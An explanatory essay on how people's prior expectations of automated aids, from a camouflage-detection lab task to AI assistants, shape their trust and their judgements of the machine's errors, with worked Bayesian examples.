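# How prior trust in a machine shapes the errors and successes people notice

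## Automated aids, trust and outcomes that are hard to judge

An automated aid is a machine that gives a person a judgement or warning, which the person may follow or ignore. Examples include cockpit alarms, ships' navigation systems, and AI programs that offer a diagnosis or an answer. People who work with an aid form an impression of how often it is right, and this affects how much they use it. They often have little evidence for this impression, because on many occasions nobody tells them whether the aid was right. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have therefore asked how much of the impression comes from the machine's record and how much from what the person already believed about machines.

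One laboratory task recurs in this research. A student sees a photograph of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, on a computer screen for about three quarters of a second. About half of the photographs contain a single soldier in some degree of camouflage. Some of the soldiers are easy to spot and others are very hard. A "contrast detector" then displays either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. The student decides, with no time limit, whether a soldier was there, and rates his or her confidence on a five-point scale.

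*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes this procedure. The researchers told the students that the detector was a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being, and that missing a soldier was as serious a mistake as reporting one who was not there. In the full experiment, reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students judged 226 slides. Some worked alone, and the others had a detector that was correct about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

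The detector's verdict on each slide has one of four outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers tell a signal from its background.

| | Soldier in the slide | No soldier in the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Detector shows "present" | Hit | False alarm |
| Detector shows "absent" | Miss | Correct rejection |

The aid's reliability is the share of slides it classifies correctly, calculated as hits plus correct rejections divided by the total number of slides. A detector with 90 percent reliability makes 20 errors in 200 slides. The reliability figure doesn't show whether those errors are misses or false alarms, a difference that would matter a great deal to a patrol. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who found that the alarm threshold with the best results for an aid on its own did not give the best results for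 the aid and its operator together.

### Why the student often cannot tell

If the screen shows "present", the outcome was a hit or a false alarm; if it shows "absent", it was a miss or a correct rejection. To tell which, the student has to know whether there was a soldier in the photograph. By then the photograph has gone, so the student has only the memory of a brief look at it.

A student who clearly saw a soldier and then reads "absent" on the screen has seen the detector miss. This is an obvious error, which is an error the aid makes when the person is nearly sure of the right answer. If the student saw nothing and the screen shows "present", the detector may have found a well-hidden soldier or reacted to a bush. Even when the student and the detector agree that no one is there, both may have missed a well-camouflaged soldier, and the student will have no sign of the mistake. Cases like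 these, in which the person cannot tell with confidence whether the aid was right, are ambiguous outcomes, and the task produces many of them.

Seeing a soldier is almost conclusive evidence that one was there, but failing to see one in under a second is only weak evidence that none was. The aid's obvious errors in this task should therefore be mostly misses, while most of its false alarms remain open to doubt.

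Outside the laboratory, an ambiguous outcome can last much longer than one slide. Lee and See's research review, *Trust in automation*, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Since the person cannot look up the aid's reliability, he or she has to estimate it. Perceived reliability is this estimate, the share of occasions on which the person believes the aid is correct. Prior expectation is the reliability the person assumes before seeing the evidence. For example, if a detector is correct 75 percent of the time, a student might expect 95 percent before using it and believe 85 percent afterward.

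Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is one of the beliefs, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which means acting on the aid's output, is a behaviour. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An experimenter who records only whether people followed the aid therefore cannot infer their opinion of it directly.

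A model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman defines trust more narrowly, as the perceived probability that the system will perform correctly in a given situation. The wider definition has the advantage of allowing that a person can judge an aid's record accurately and still feel uneasy about depending on it.

Lee and See also distinguish two ways trust can fit a machine badly. Calibration is the match between how much people trust a machine and what it can do. People overtrust a machine when their trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrust it when their trust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely people's trust distinguishes between better and worse machines. If students trusted the 60 percent detector nearly as much as the 90 percent one, their resolution would be poor, even if their average level of trust was about right.

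People can rely on a warning system both by acting when the alarm sounds and by taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Someone who has heard many false alarms may stop responding to the alarm but still trust its silence. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) accordingly distinguish dependence, reliance and compliance when measuring how people use automation. In this vocabulary, compliance usually means responding to the alarm, and reliance, in a narrower sense than the one above, means trusting the silence.

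Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who introduced them in 1997. Dzindolet and colleagues tie the "should" to a rational decision maker, who relies on the aid whenever doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. For the slide task they turned both ideas into conditional probabilities:

- misuse = P(student errs | detector errs)
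- disuse = P(student errs | detector is correct)

By this measure, misuse was the more common fault among students who saw the verdict before answering. But the measure is rough. If a student ignored the detector completely and got a fifth of the slides wrong, and those errors were unrelated to the detector's, both probabilities would be about 0.20. The first would count as misuse even though the student never relied on the detector. Slides that are hard for the detector may also be hard for people, which would raise the misuse figure further.

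Whether a person should follow the aid also depends on how well the person would do without it. Perceived utility, as Dzindolet and colleagues define it, is the result of comparing the aid's perceived reliability with the perceived reliability of one's own judgement. Someone who believes a detector is 75 percent reliable should follow it if they expect to get 60 percent of the slides right alone, but not if they expect to get 90 percent right. An error in either estimate can lead to misuse or disuse. For example, people who judge the aid accurately may still rely on it too little because they overestimate their own ability.

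### Automation bias and bias toward automation

A footnote in the 2001 Army report distinguishes two terms that are easy to confuse. Automation bias, a term from Mosier and Skitka, is the use of a machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Bias toward automation is the initial belief that an automated aid will outperform a human one. In the slide task, students show this bias when they predict, before seeing any verdicts, that the detector will make fewer errors than another student.

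Relying on an automated aid to save effort is different from having a high opinion of it, and either can occur without the other. A tired student with no particular regard for the detector may copy its verdict because it is already on the screen, and someone who admires computers may still search every photograph carefully. Dzindolet and colleagues add that they would expect people to rely on a human adviser's answer to save effort in the same way.

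The Army report begins with an accident that shows how hard it is to tell automation bias from trust after the event. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending toward Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigational beacon into the flight management system. The system listed the matching beacons, and the crew selected the first, which was at Bogota, several dozen miles behind the aircraft. The aircraft turned toward Bogota and soon afterwards hit a mountain, killing all but four of the 163 people on board. Selecting the first item on the list fits the description of automation bias quite well, but we can infer very little from it about how reliable the pilots thought the system was. They may never have considered the question.

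Experimenters can prevent the shortcut by changing the order of events. In a second version of the slide task, the students looked at the photograph, gave their answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's verdict. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count for payment on ten randomly drawn slides, with each correct decision earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Disuse was the most common fault in this version, which Dzindolet and colleagues take as indirect evidence that automation bias had been at work in the first. The evidence is indirect because the versions differ in more than the order of events. The first measures an error rate over a couple of hundred judgements, while the second measures a single choice about money at the end.

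Bias toward automation is a prior expectation, so it matters more than automation bias for how people judge a machine's competence. Automation bias affects those judgments indirectly. A student who copies the machine's verdict without looking hard at the photograph has less independent evidence about whether the verdict was right, and so faces more ambiguous outcomes.

### What expectations do to judgements of people

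Social psychologists had studied how expectations affect people's interpretation of ambiguous evidence well before the contrast detector was built. The closest precedent is an experiment in Darley and Gross's *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects* (1983). Seventy Princeton undergraduates, who believed they were trying out an evaluation form for teachers, watched a film of a nine-year-old fourth grader called Hannah and estimated her level in several school subjects.

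Thirty students saw a girl named Hannah in a bare, fenced school yard among run-down two-family houses, and read that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Thirty others saw her in a tree-lined park in a suburb of large homes, and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a free-lance writer. Half of each group rated her at once. The others all watched the same twelve-minute film of her answering 25 test problems before rating her. Darley and Gross had scripted her performance to be inconsistent. She got some easy and some hard problems right, missed others of both kinds, and was sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted. Another ten students saw only the test film and learned nothing about her background. Their ratings averaged close to her actual grade and varied a good deal, except in mathematics, where they were somewhat lower and more uniform.

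Students who knew only Hannah's background too placed her near her grade level, and their ratings of rich and poor Hannah differed reliably in only one of three subject areas. On a further list of traits and skills, they ticked "insufficient information" for 43 percent of the items. Among students who had also watched the test, the figure was 22 percent, and the ratings were further apart in all three areas, with rich Hannah placed above her grade level and poor Hannah below it. The test favoured neither view, yet students who watched it disagreed more than those who hadn't, and those who rated her high and those who rated her low both cited the test as their reason.

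The questionnaires suggest how viewers came to judge the same performance differently. Those who saw the well-off Hannah placed the test at a grade level of 4.8, while those who saw the poor Hannah placed it at 3.9, which made the same mistakes easier to excuse in the well-off girl. The first group believed she had solved 94 percent of the easy problems, and the second group 79 percent. Their estimates were 69 and 53 percent for the moderate problems, but nearly equal for the difficult ones (37 and 36 percent). Each group also tended to pick behaviour that fit its expectation as the most informative.

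Each of these moves has a counterpart in the slide task. A student who thinks highly of the detector can decide that a doubtful slide was exceptionally hard, or remember more of its verdicts as correct than really were. Hannah's viewers saw the answer cards and could in principle have marked every answer, but her mixed performance left her ability unclear. With the detector, it is unclear even whether each verdict was right. There is also less reason to expect the initial caution. The Princeton students seem to have felt that a child's neighbourhood was a poor basis for judging her, and few people would have such scruples about a computer.

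The experiment had only 15 students in each main group, and the difference in the estimated number of correct answers across all the problems was only marginally reliable. Ratings of Hannah's motivation, sociability and emotional maturity differed with her background whether or not students had seen the test, so the pattern of holding back first and diverging later did not extend to everything they judged. A 1995 attempt by Baron, Albright and Malloy to reproduce the pattern failed. Jussim, a social psychologist who has written at length on expectancy effects, says the field's great enthusiasm for them has passed, and that it often led scholars to treat them as a major force in social life. The study is best read as a clear description of a mechanism that could also operate with machines, but experiments with machines would have to show whether it does and how strongly.

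A second line of research finds that people also remember what they did not expect. In a 1992 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Stangor and McMillan found that people who had to recall what someone had done tended to do better with behaviour that violated their expectations. In recognition tests, where people see an item and say whether they met it before, the result depended on the scoring. Scores that corrected for guessing favoured unexpected items, while uncorrected scores favoured expected ones, because people tend to say they saw anything that fits their expectations, including things they never saw.

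Both parts of that finding apply to the detector. A student may remember an obvious miss for the whole session. When asked later about the many slides they don't clearly remember, the same student may assume the detector did what such a machine would normally do.

Later work has not settled whether people remember expected or surprising events better. Yacoby and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, discuss a U-shaped pattern, in which people remember both highly expected and highly surprising events better than events in between. According to one theory of this pattern, the medial prefrontal cortex quickly fits expected events into existing knowledge, while the hippocampus records unexpected ones. The review *Motivation and prediction-driven processing of social memoranda* notes that accounts of the brain as a predicting organ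 imply that violations should receive extra processing, yet people often remember social events better when the events match their predictions.

### Assimilation and contrast

These findings suggest two rival predictions about a person who expects a machine to be reliable. Assimilation means reading an event as more consistent with the expectation than the evidence alone supports. Contrast means giving an event extra weight because it violates the expectation. (The contrast detector's name refers to light and dark in a photograph and has nothing to do with the second term.)

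A student might expect near perfection from a detector that is 90 percent reliable. Over 200 slides, the detector makes 20 errors, of which perhaps four are obvious. If the student assimilates the other 16 to that expectation, they pass as correct verdicts, and the student leaves believing that the detector was right 196 times out of 200, or 98 percent. If contrast dominates, the student gives the four obvious errors much more weight than four errors deserve, and may estimate a reliability well below 90 percent.

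The predicted effects reverse when expectations are low. Under assimilation, a student who thinks little of the detector will blame it for many of the disagreements in which it was right. Under contrast, the student should give the detector more credit for a single undeniable success, such as finding a soldier whom the student had overlooked and the experimenter then pointed out, than they would give a machine with a good reputation for the same success.

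Contrast and assimilation are both harder to demonstrate than they may seem. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students who began with a good opinion of an aid came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err. Contrast predicts this, but any sensible person would trust an aid somewhat less after seeing it make a mistake. To isolate contrast, an experimenter has to show that the same error reduces trust more when expectations were high than when they were low, or that trust falls further than the error justifies. Assimilation is similarly hard to isolate because someone with good grounds for thinking a machine reliable is right to give it some benefit of the doubt. They are biased only if they give it more than those grounds justify.

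One student could show both effects within a few minutes. The most natural way to separate them is by how sure the person is of the right answer. When the soldier was barely visible, or not visible at all, the student's expectation could determine what they thought had happened. When the soldier stood in plain view and the screen showed "absent", the error was clear, and its clash with the expectation may be why it counted for so much. This division is only a conjecture so far, and it leaves open how obvious an error has to be before one effect replaces the other.

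## What people expect of a machine before they use it

Assimilation and contrast both depend on what a person expected, so researchers need to measure the expectation before the person sees how the machine performs. They usually ask for an estimate. For example, a student estimates how many errors a detector will make in 200 slides, or what percentage of the time an automated system will be right.

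In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments on automated and human aids with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The researchers told students that their aid was imperfect. On average the students still predicted that a machine would make only 14.19 errors in 200 trials and that a person would make 46.17, which correspond to reliabilities of about 93 percent and 77 percent. Guessing on every trial would produce about 100 errors, so the students evidently expected a human aid to be fairly good and a machine to be much better.

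Even the best detector in the 2001 slide experiment, at 90 percent, would have scored below the students' average prediction. The students had little information to base their predictions on. Computers at the time were very good at arithmetic but poor at finding objects in cluttered photographs, so anyone who judged the detector by the computers they used every day would have expected too much of it.

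### How far a short description moves the expectation

Mayer and colleagues measured what people expect of automation in general and then tried to change it. In their first study, 53 Georgia Tech undergraduates read a definition of automation and estimated how often automated systems perform as designed and intended. Two randomly formed groups gave average estimates of 87.18 and 90.25 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About ten minutes later, the experimenter read out a description of an automated warehouse management system. The group that heard a favourable description expected the system to perform correctly 95.17 percent of the time, while the group that heard an unfavourable one expected 71.52 percent.

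The general figures of 87 and 90 percent are close to the 93 percent that students predicted for a machine in the 2002 experiments, but it is not obvious what the general figures refer to. Most of the Georgia Tech students said they had no particular system in mind. The others mentioned devices such as cash machines, in-car navigation, office computers and alarms. Mayer and colleagues point out that such devices are fairly robust and their mistakes often harmless, so people who apply the same figure to a complex and unfamiliar system may be using the wrong comparison. The phrase "as designed" also makes the figures harder to interpret, because a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is arguably working as designed even though its warning is false.

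The two descriptions of the warehouse system were the same length but differed in the company's history, its technology, how much the system had been tested, and how well it was expected to perform. The report includes the versions from a later study of the same kind of system. In the favourable one, the company had worked in the field since 1975 and had released two earlier products. Its current system was the industry standard for accuracy and would work "at a high level with no performance errors". In the unfavourable one, the company had started in 2000 and the system was its first prototype. Testing had not begun, the designers were "unsure" how accurate the system would be, and listeners were told to expect low performance with some errors.

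These texts help to explain why estimates varied much more in the unfavourable group than in the favourable one, a difference that Mayer and colleagues note but do not account for. The standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was 19.56 percentage points in the unfavourable group and 3.93 in the favourable group. "No performance errors" leaves little room for interpretation, and no estimate can exceed 100 percent, but "a low level with some errors" could reasonably mean 50 percent to one student and 85 to another. If even the designers don't know how accurate the system is, listeners also have to rely on their own opinions of machines, which differ.

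An experimenter who uses such a description to create low expectations will therefore get a mixed group. Some members will expect the machine to fail constantly, while others will expect nearly as much of it as the people who heard the favourable version. If this group later reacts to the machine differently from the group that heard the favourable version, their average expectations may not explain much of the difference.

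The students may also have been partly repeating what they had just heard. But the favourable group still allowed for about five errors in a hundred, although they were presumably told to expect none. A second study, of 21 students using a collision warning system for tractors, gives some further evidence against this explanation. Students who heard the favourable description expected the system to detect objects correctly 85.67 percent of the time. Those who heard that it was a prototype expected 58.57 percent, and their answers again varied the most. The two groups also went on to use the system differently, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only reciting a number. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers lost a third of their data to a simulator fault.

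A third group in the tractor study heard that the system was highly reliable but might make errors, and the experimenter explained what a miss and a false alarm were. They expected 76.89 percent, well below the 93 percent expected by students who had also heard that their machine was imperfect. The tasks and questions differed too much to say whether explaining the errors caused the gap.

### The perfect automation schema

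Researchers often attribute high expectations of machines to the perfect automation schema. A schema is a general idea of how a kind of thing behaves, which people use to interpret particular cases. People with this schema believe that machines perform almost without error, and are unforgiving when machines fail.

A person can hold either belief without the other. One person might expect a detector to be right 95 percent of the time and not be bothered by a mistake, because 95 percent allows for mistakes. Another might have no strong view of how good it will be, but think that a machine either works or is broken, so a single error would convince them that it is broken. Researchers call the first component high expectations and the second all-or-none thinking. All-or-none thinking is sensible for a machine like a pocket calculator, which is probably faulty if it gets one sum wrong. It makes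 less sense for a detector that works from uncertain evidence, because even a well-built one will make errors.

The predictions from 2002 fit the name of the schema rather badly. Students who expect 14 errors in 200 trials do not expect perfection, and the first few errors they see should not surprise them. But 14 was an average, and some students may have predicted no errors and others 40. To find out whether people who hold the schema react differently, researchers needed to measure it in each person.

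Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire with separate scales for the schema's two components, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. In two studies, people filled it in, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted the aids. Scores on the two scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid made errors, but people who scored high on expectations did not. Huber and colleagues concluded that the scales might measure two different things, and that all-or-none thinking came closer to what researchers had meant by the schema.

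Here the size of people's disappointment was related to what they believed an error means, and a high opinion of machines was not enough to produce it. This result fits poorly with a simple contrast account, in which the people who expect the most of a machine are the most disappointed by its errors.

In two simulator studies in which people worked with a robot, those with higher expectations of automation trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. The same was true of F-16 pilots asked about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. These pilots were judging a real system and had a strong personal interest in whether it worked, so the link between expectations and trust is not limited to students in a laboratory.

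The findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The simulator and pilot studies measured how much people trusted a machine, while Huber and colleagues measured how far trust fell after errors. A person's general expectations may affect how much they trust a machine at first, and all-or-none thinking may affect how steeply that trust drops. It is less clear whether expectations cause trust. Saying that automated systems are nearly always right expresses much the same attitude as saying that one trusts them, so a correlation between the two answers is unsurprising.

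The questionnaire is another reason for caution. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who published a revised version in 2022, noted that the original had shown poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions intended to measure the same belief did not agree well with one another. Such a noisy scale tends to hide real relationships, so a finding that one component had no effect may only show that the scale measured it badly.

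Gibson and colleagues wrote new questions for both components and checked in a second sample that the answers still formed two groups. The new scale was acceptably consistent, and it predicted three outcomes about as well as the old one: how trustworthy people thought a system was, how much they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use. If noise had been the main problem, the better scale should have predicted more. Perhaps the schema has only a modest influence on those outcomes, however carefully researchers measure it.

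### Better than which person?

Whether people expect a machine to outperform a person depends on which person they compare it with. Lerch and colleagues found in 1997 that people trusted an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, more than a human novice but not more than a human expert. In the slide task, the human alternative to the detector was another student with no special training in finding soldiers. The gap between 14 and 46 predicted errors may therefore reflect a low opinion of untrained observers as much as a high opinion of machines. If the alternative had been an experienced army scout, students might well have preferred the scout.

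Later studies conflict on whether people favour human or automated advisers. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Who's the real expert here?* presented people with a human and an automated adviser at the same time, and found that they trusted the human more. They trusted the automated adviser more only when it was described as having far better credentials. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for the schema.

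Differences between the studies could explain some of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues measured how far people followed advice, and people can follow advice without believing that the adviser is nearly infallible. Someone estimating a quantity from a picture may think only that a computer is less likely than a stranger to be wildly wrong. When a human and a machine give advice side by side, people may also notice qualities, such as responsibility for the outcome, that they don't think of when they see only one adviser. Labeling an aid an "expert" or a "novice" also affects how people treat it, and experimenters have used these labels to create different expectations of identical machines.

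This evidence suggests that people often expect an unfamiliar machine to do better than an untrained person. It gives much less reason to think that they expect the machine to do better than a specialist, so it supports a narrower claim than the schema's name implies.

### What people expect of AI systems

A camouflage detector does one task, but a person may use the same AI assistant to correct a letter, plan a holiday and identify a plant, and the assistant can be good at one task and bad at another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people's expectations also vary by task.

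The 240 American participants used a simulated AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatically correct, plan a one-day trip, and answer questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. The researchers had written the assistant's answers in advance so that 30 percent were right on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to answer correctly.

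The kind of task made little difference to what participants expected. After Biswas and colleagues accounted for participants' beliefs at the end of the previous task and some of their personal traits, average expectations for the three tasks were within three points of one another. Participants could not have known the scripted accuracies and had little reason to guess them, since being right 30 percent of the time on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. Still, if they had held separate views of how well AI handles grammar, travel and pictures, their expectations would probably have varied more.

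Differences between people were much larger. Participants had rated their general readiness to trust automation on a five-point scale. Before seeing the assistant do anything, they expected it to be right 8.43 points more often for each additional point on that scale. People who scored higher for AI literacy also expected more, by about two points for each point on the literacy scale.

Experience with one task also affected expectations of the next. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher than others after one task tended to start the next with expectations about 3 points higher. Part of this is because some people give high ratings throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the relationship almost disappeared, though this is a weak test with only two observations per person. The assistant's actual accuracy provides better evidence because participants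 did the tasks in random order. People who had just used an assistant that was 90 percent accurate began the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than people who had just used one that was 30 percent accurate.

Biswas and colleagues regard any such carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. If an assistant is very bad at grammar, that is some evidence about the quality of the whole product. A carryover of five points for a 60-point difference in accuracy might even be sensible.

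Users of real systems do sometimes distinguish between tasks. In interviews about ChatGPT in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people said that errors often came up on very specific or technical topics. One thought the program was right more often on logical or factual questions than on questions about society. Some users expected accurate answers at first and grew cautious after they noticed errors. Another user said they could sometimes recognize a wrong answer by its "weird" phrasing. Someone who relies on that sign will miss errors in fluent prose and continue to think the program more accurate than it is.

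People may form separate expectations of an AI's moral judgement. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes research at the Wharton School in which people at first said they would rather have ethical advice from a human. They then had trouble telling human advice from AI advice, and their reluctance about AI advice shrank as they saw more of it. A person can therefore think highly of AI on questions of fact and poorly of it on questions of right and wrong before testing either opinion.

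People can also interpret the same percentage differently. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports a survey of how accurate people require AI to be, not how accurate they expect it to be. The survey did not define "accuracy", so each respondent could decide what it meant for their own tasks. Ninety percent accuracy might mean that nine out of ten summaries are faultless, or that every summary is about nine tenths right, in which case each one would need checking.

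### Why one expectation of "AI" fits no particular system

Even on a single kind of task, AI systems differ too much for one figure to describe them all. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can answer a question or decline to. The firm's *All evaluations* lists two results from this test that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

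In October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm put this rate at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and at 11 and 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A user could easily think of these leading models as much the same.

To see what the difference means for a user, let *a* be a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate. The model gives wrong answers to a share (1 − *a*)*h* of all questions, so the chance that an answer is correct, given that the model has offered one, is

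*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 59 percent of the remaining 40 wrongly, or about 24 questions, and declines the other 16, so about 72 percent of the answers a user sees are right. The second answers only 4 percent of its remaining 40 wrongly, or fewer than two questions, so about 97 percent of its answers are right. A user who expects "AI" to be right 85 percent of the time will trust the first model too much and the second too little. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust has poor resolution, even though 85 percent is about the average for the two models.

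Accuracy and hallucination rate can rank real models quite differently. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67 percent, while a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer correctly. The firm advises choosing a model for the task at hand rather than for its general performance.

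Users of the two hypothetical models would also have very different chances to correct a mistaken expectation. When the second model can't answer a question correctly, it nearly always declines to answer, which the user can see. The first usually gives an answer, and a user who doesn't already know the facts has no direct way to tell its 24 wrong answers from its 60 right ones.

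## Judging whether the machine was right when nobody says

A person who cannot look up the right answer still has their own answer, some sense of how sure they are of it, and an opinion of how often the machine is right. They can use probability theory to combine these and work out how likely the machine's answer is to be right.

### What a disagreement implies

Consider the version of the slide task in which students answer before they see the detector's verdict. Let *s* be a student's confidence in an answer, meaning the probability that it is correct, and let *r* be the reliability the student believes the detector has. There are only two possible answers, so when the student and the detector disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the detector is right and the student wrong is *r*(1 − *s*), and the probability that the student is right and the detector wrong is (1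 − *r*)*s*. Given a disagreement, the chance that the detector is right is therefore

*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s*].

The formula assumes that the detector and the student err independently, so the detector is no more likely to err on slides the student gets wrong than on slides the student gets right. It also assumes that the student's confidence is accurate. If a student who feels 60 percent sure isn't right on about 60 percent of such slides, the result will be off.

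Suppose a student looking for a soldier in a slide sees what is probably a bush, answers "absent" with 60 percent confidence, and then reads "present" on the detector's screen. If the student believes the detector is 95 percent reliable, the chance that it is right is (0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6), or about 0.93. If the student believes it is 70 percent reliable, the chance is about 0.61. On another slide, the student sees a soldier in plain view, is 99 percent sure, and reads "absent". The chance that the detector is right is now about 0.16 if the student believes it is 95 percent reliable, and about 0.02 if the student believes it is 70 percent reliable.

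| Chance that the detector is right when it disagrees | Student 60 percent sure | Student 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Student believes it is 95 percent reliable | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Student believes it is 70 percent reliable | 0.61 | 0.02 |

On the unclear slide, the student's expectation determines whether they should be nearly certain or have only a weak hunch. On the obvious one, the student should conclude that the detector missed the soldier whatever they expected of it, although someone who thinks very highly of it should still allow a one-in-six chance that they imagined him. In general, the detector is more likely than the student to be right whenever *r* is greater than *s*. This is the comparison behind perceived utility, applied to one slide at a time.

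People reason like this all the time without anyone calling it prejudice. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who says she saw a coyote walk past her house, and later says she saw a polar bear. The evidence is of the same kind both times, but a sensible listener believes only the first report, because coyotes live in the nearby hills and polar bears don't. A student who trusts the detector about a doubtful bush is doing something similar, but with less justification, because most people have good grounds for their beliefs about where polar bears live and not for their expectations of an unfamiliar detector. The formula gives a confident answer whether or not the expectation is well founded.

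Agreement can also seem more conclusive than it is. When the student is 60 percent sure (*s* = 0.6) and a detector with reliability *r* gives the same answer, the chance that both are right is *rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)]. That chance is 0.97 if the detector is 95 percent reliable but 0.78 if it is 70 percent reliable, so more than a fifth of agreements with the weaker detector are shared mistakes.

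### How little an unclear slide can teach

The calculation so far treats the student's opinion of the detector as fixed. A student who never learns the right answers can revise that opinion only by counting how often the detector disagrees with them. On slides where the student is 60 percent sure, a detector with 95 percent reliability would disagree on about 41 in 100, and one with 70 percent reliability on about 46. Chance moves such counts by about five in either direction. If a student who is unsure which of the two detectors they have counts 46 disagreements in 100 slides, the odds that it is the weaker one should rise by a factor of only about 1.7.

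On slides where the student is 99 percent sure, the better of the same two detectors would disagree with the student on about 6 in 100, and the weaker one on about 30 in 100. If the student sees ten of these slides and the detector disagrees on three, the odds that it is the weaker one rise by a factor of about 17. The student can therefore learn more about the detector from ten obvious slides than from a hundred unclear ones.

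The student could also work backward from *A*, the share of slides on which the two agree, to the detector's reliability:

*r* = (*A* − (1 − *s*)) / (2*s* − 1).

When *s* is 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so any chance fluctuation in *A* becomes five times as large in the estimate of *r*. For a 70 percent detector, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is about 25 percentage points after 100 slides. When *s* is 0.99, it is about 5 points, and the student would need about 2,800 unclear slides to match that precision. A student who is guessing has an *s* of 0.5, which makes the denominator zero, and *r* can't be estimated because guesses agree with any detector half the time.

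This reasoning assumes that students know their own accuracy, but they usually don't. The agreement rate stays the same if *r* and *s* are swapped. For example, a 75 percent detector and a 60 percent student should agree on 55 percent of slides, and so should a 60 percent detector and a 75 percent student. When disagreement is frequent, students who think well of machines may blame themselves for being bad at spotting soldiers, while those who think poorly of machines may blame the detector. Neither conclusion breaks a rule of probability, so an experimenter who finds two people drawing opposite conclusions from the same slides has not yet shown that either of them is biased.

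### Counting the expectation twice

The mistake comes when people use an expectation to decide what happened, and then count that decision as fresh evidence for the expectation. Take 100 unclear slides, a detector that is right on 75 of them and a student who is right on 60. If they err independently, the slides divide like this:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 45 | 30 |
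| Detector wrong | 15 | 10 |

The detector actually makes 25 errors, and it disagrees with the student on 45 slides. If the student is a believer, who expects the detector to be 95 percent reliable, they will side with it in every disagreement and have no reason to doubt it when they agree, so they will record no detector errors. A sceptic, who expects 55 percent reliability, will think the detector is slightly less reliable than they are, so they will decide all 45 disagreements in their own favour and record 45 errors.

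Given what the believer thought, siding with the detector was the right choice on every disputed slide, and it would have produced the correct answer on 30 of the 45. The error comes when the believer tallies the detector's record and counts "probably right, because it usually is" as "right". A person can therefore judge every slide sensibly and still end the session with an assimilated picture of the machine.

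Recording probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't help much. A believer who adds up the chance of a detector error on each slide gets a total of about 5, and a sceptic gets about 44. These are almost exactly the totals they expected beforehand, because the probabilities they added up came mostly from those expectations. Someone who treats the total as a test result still counts the expectation twice.

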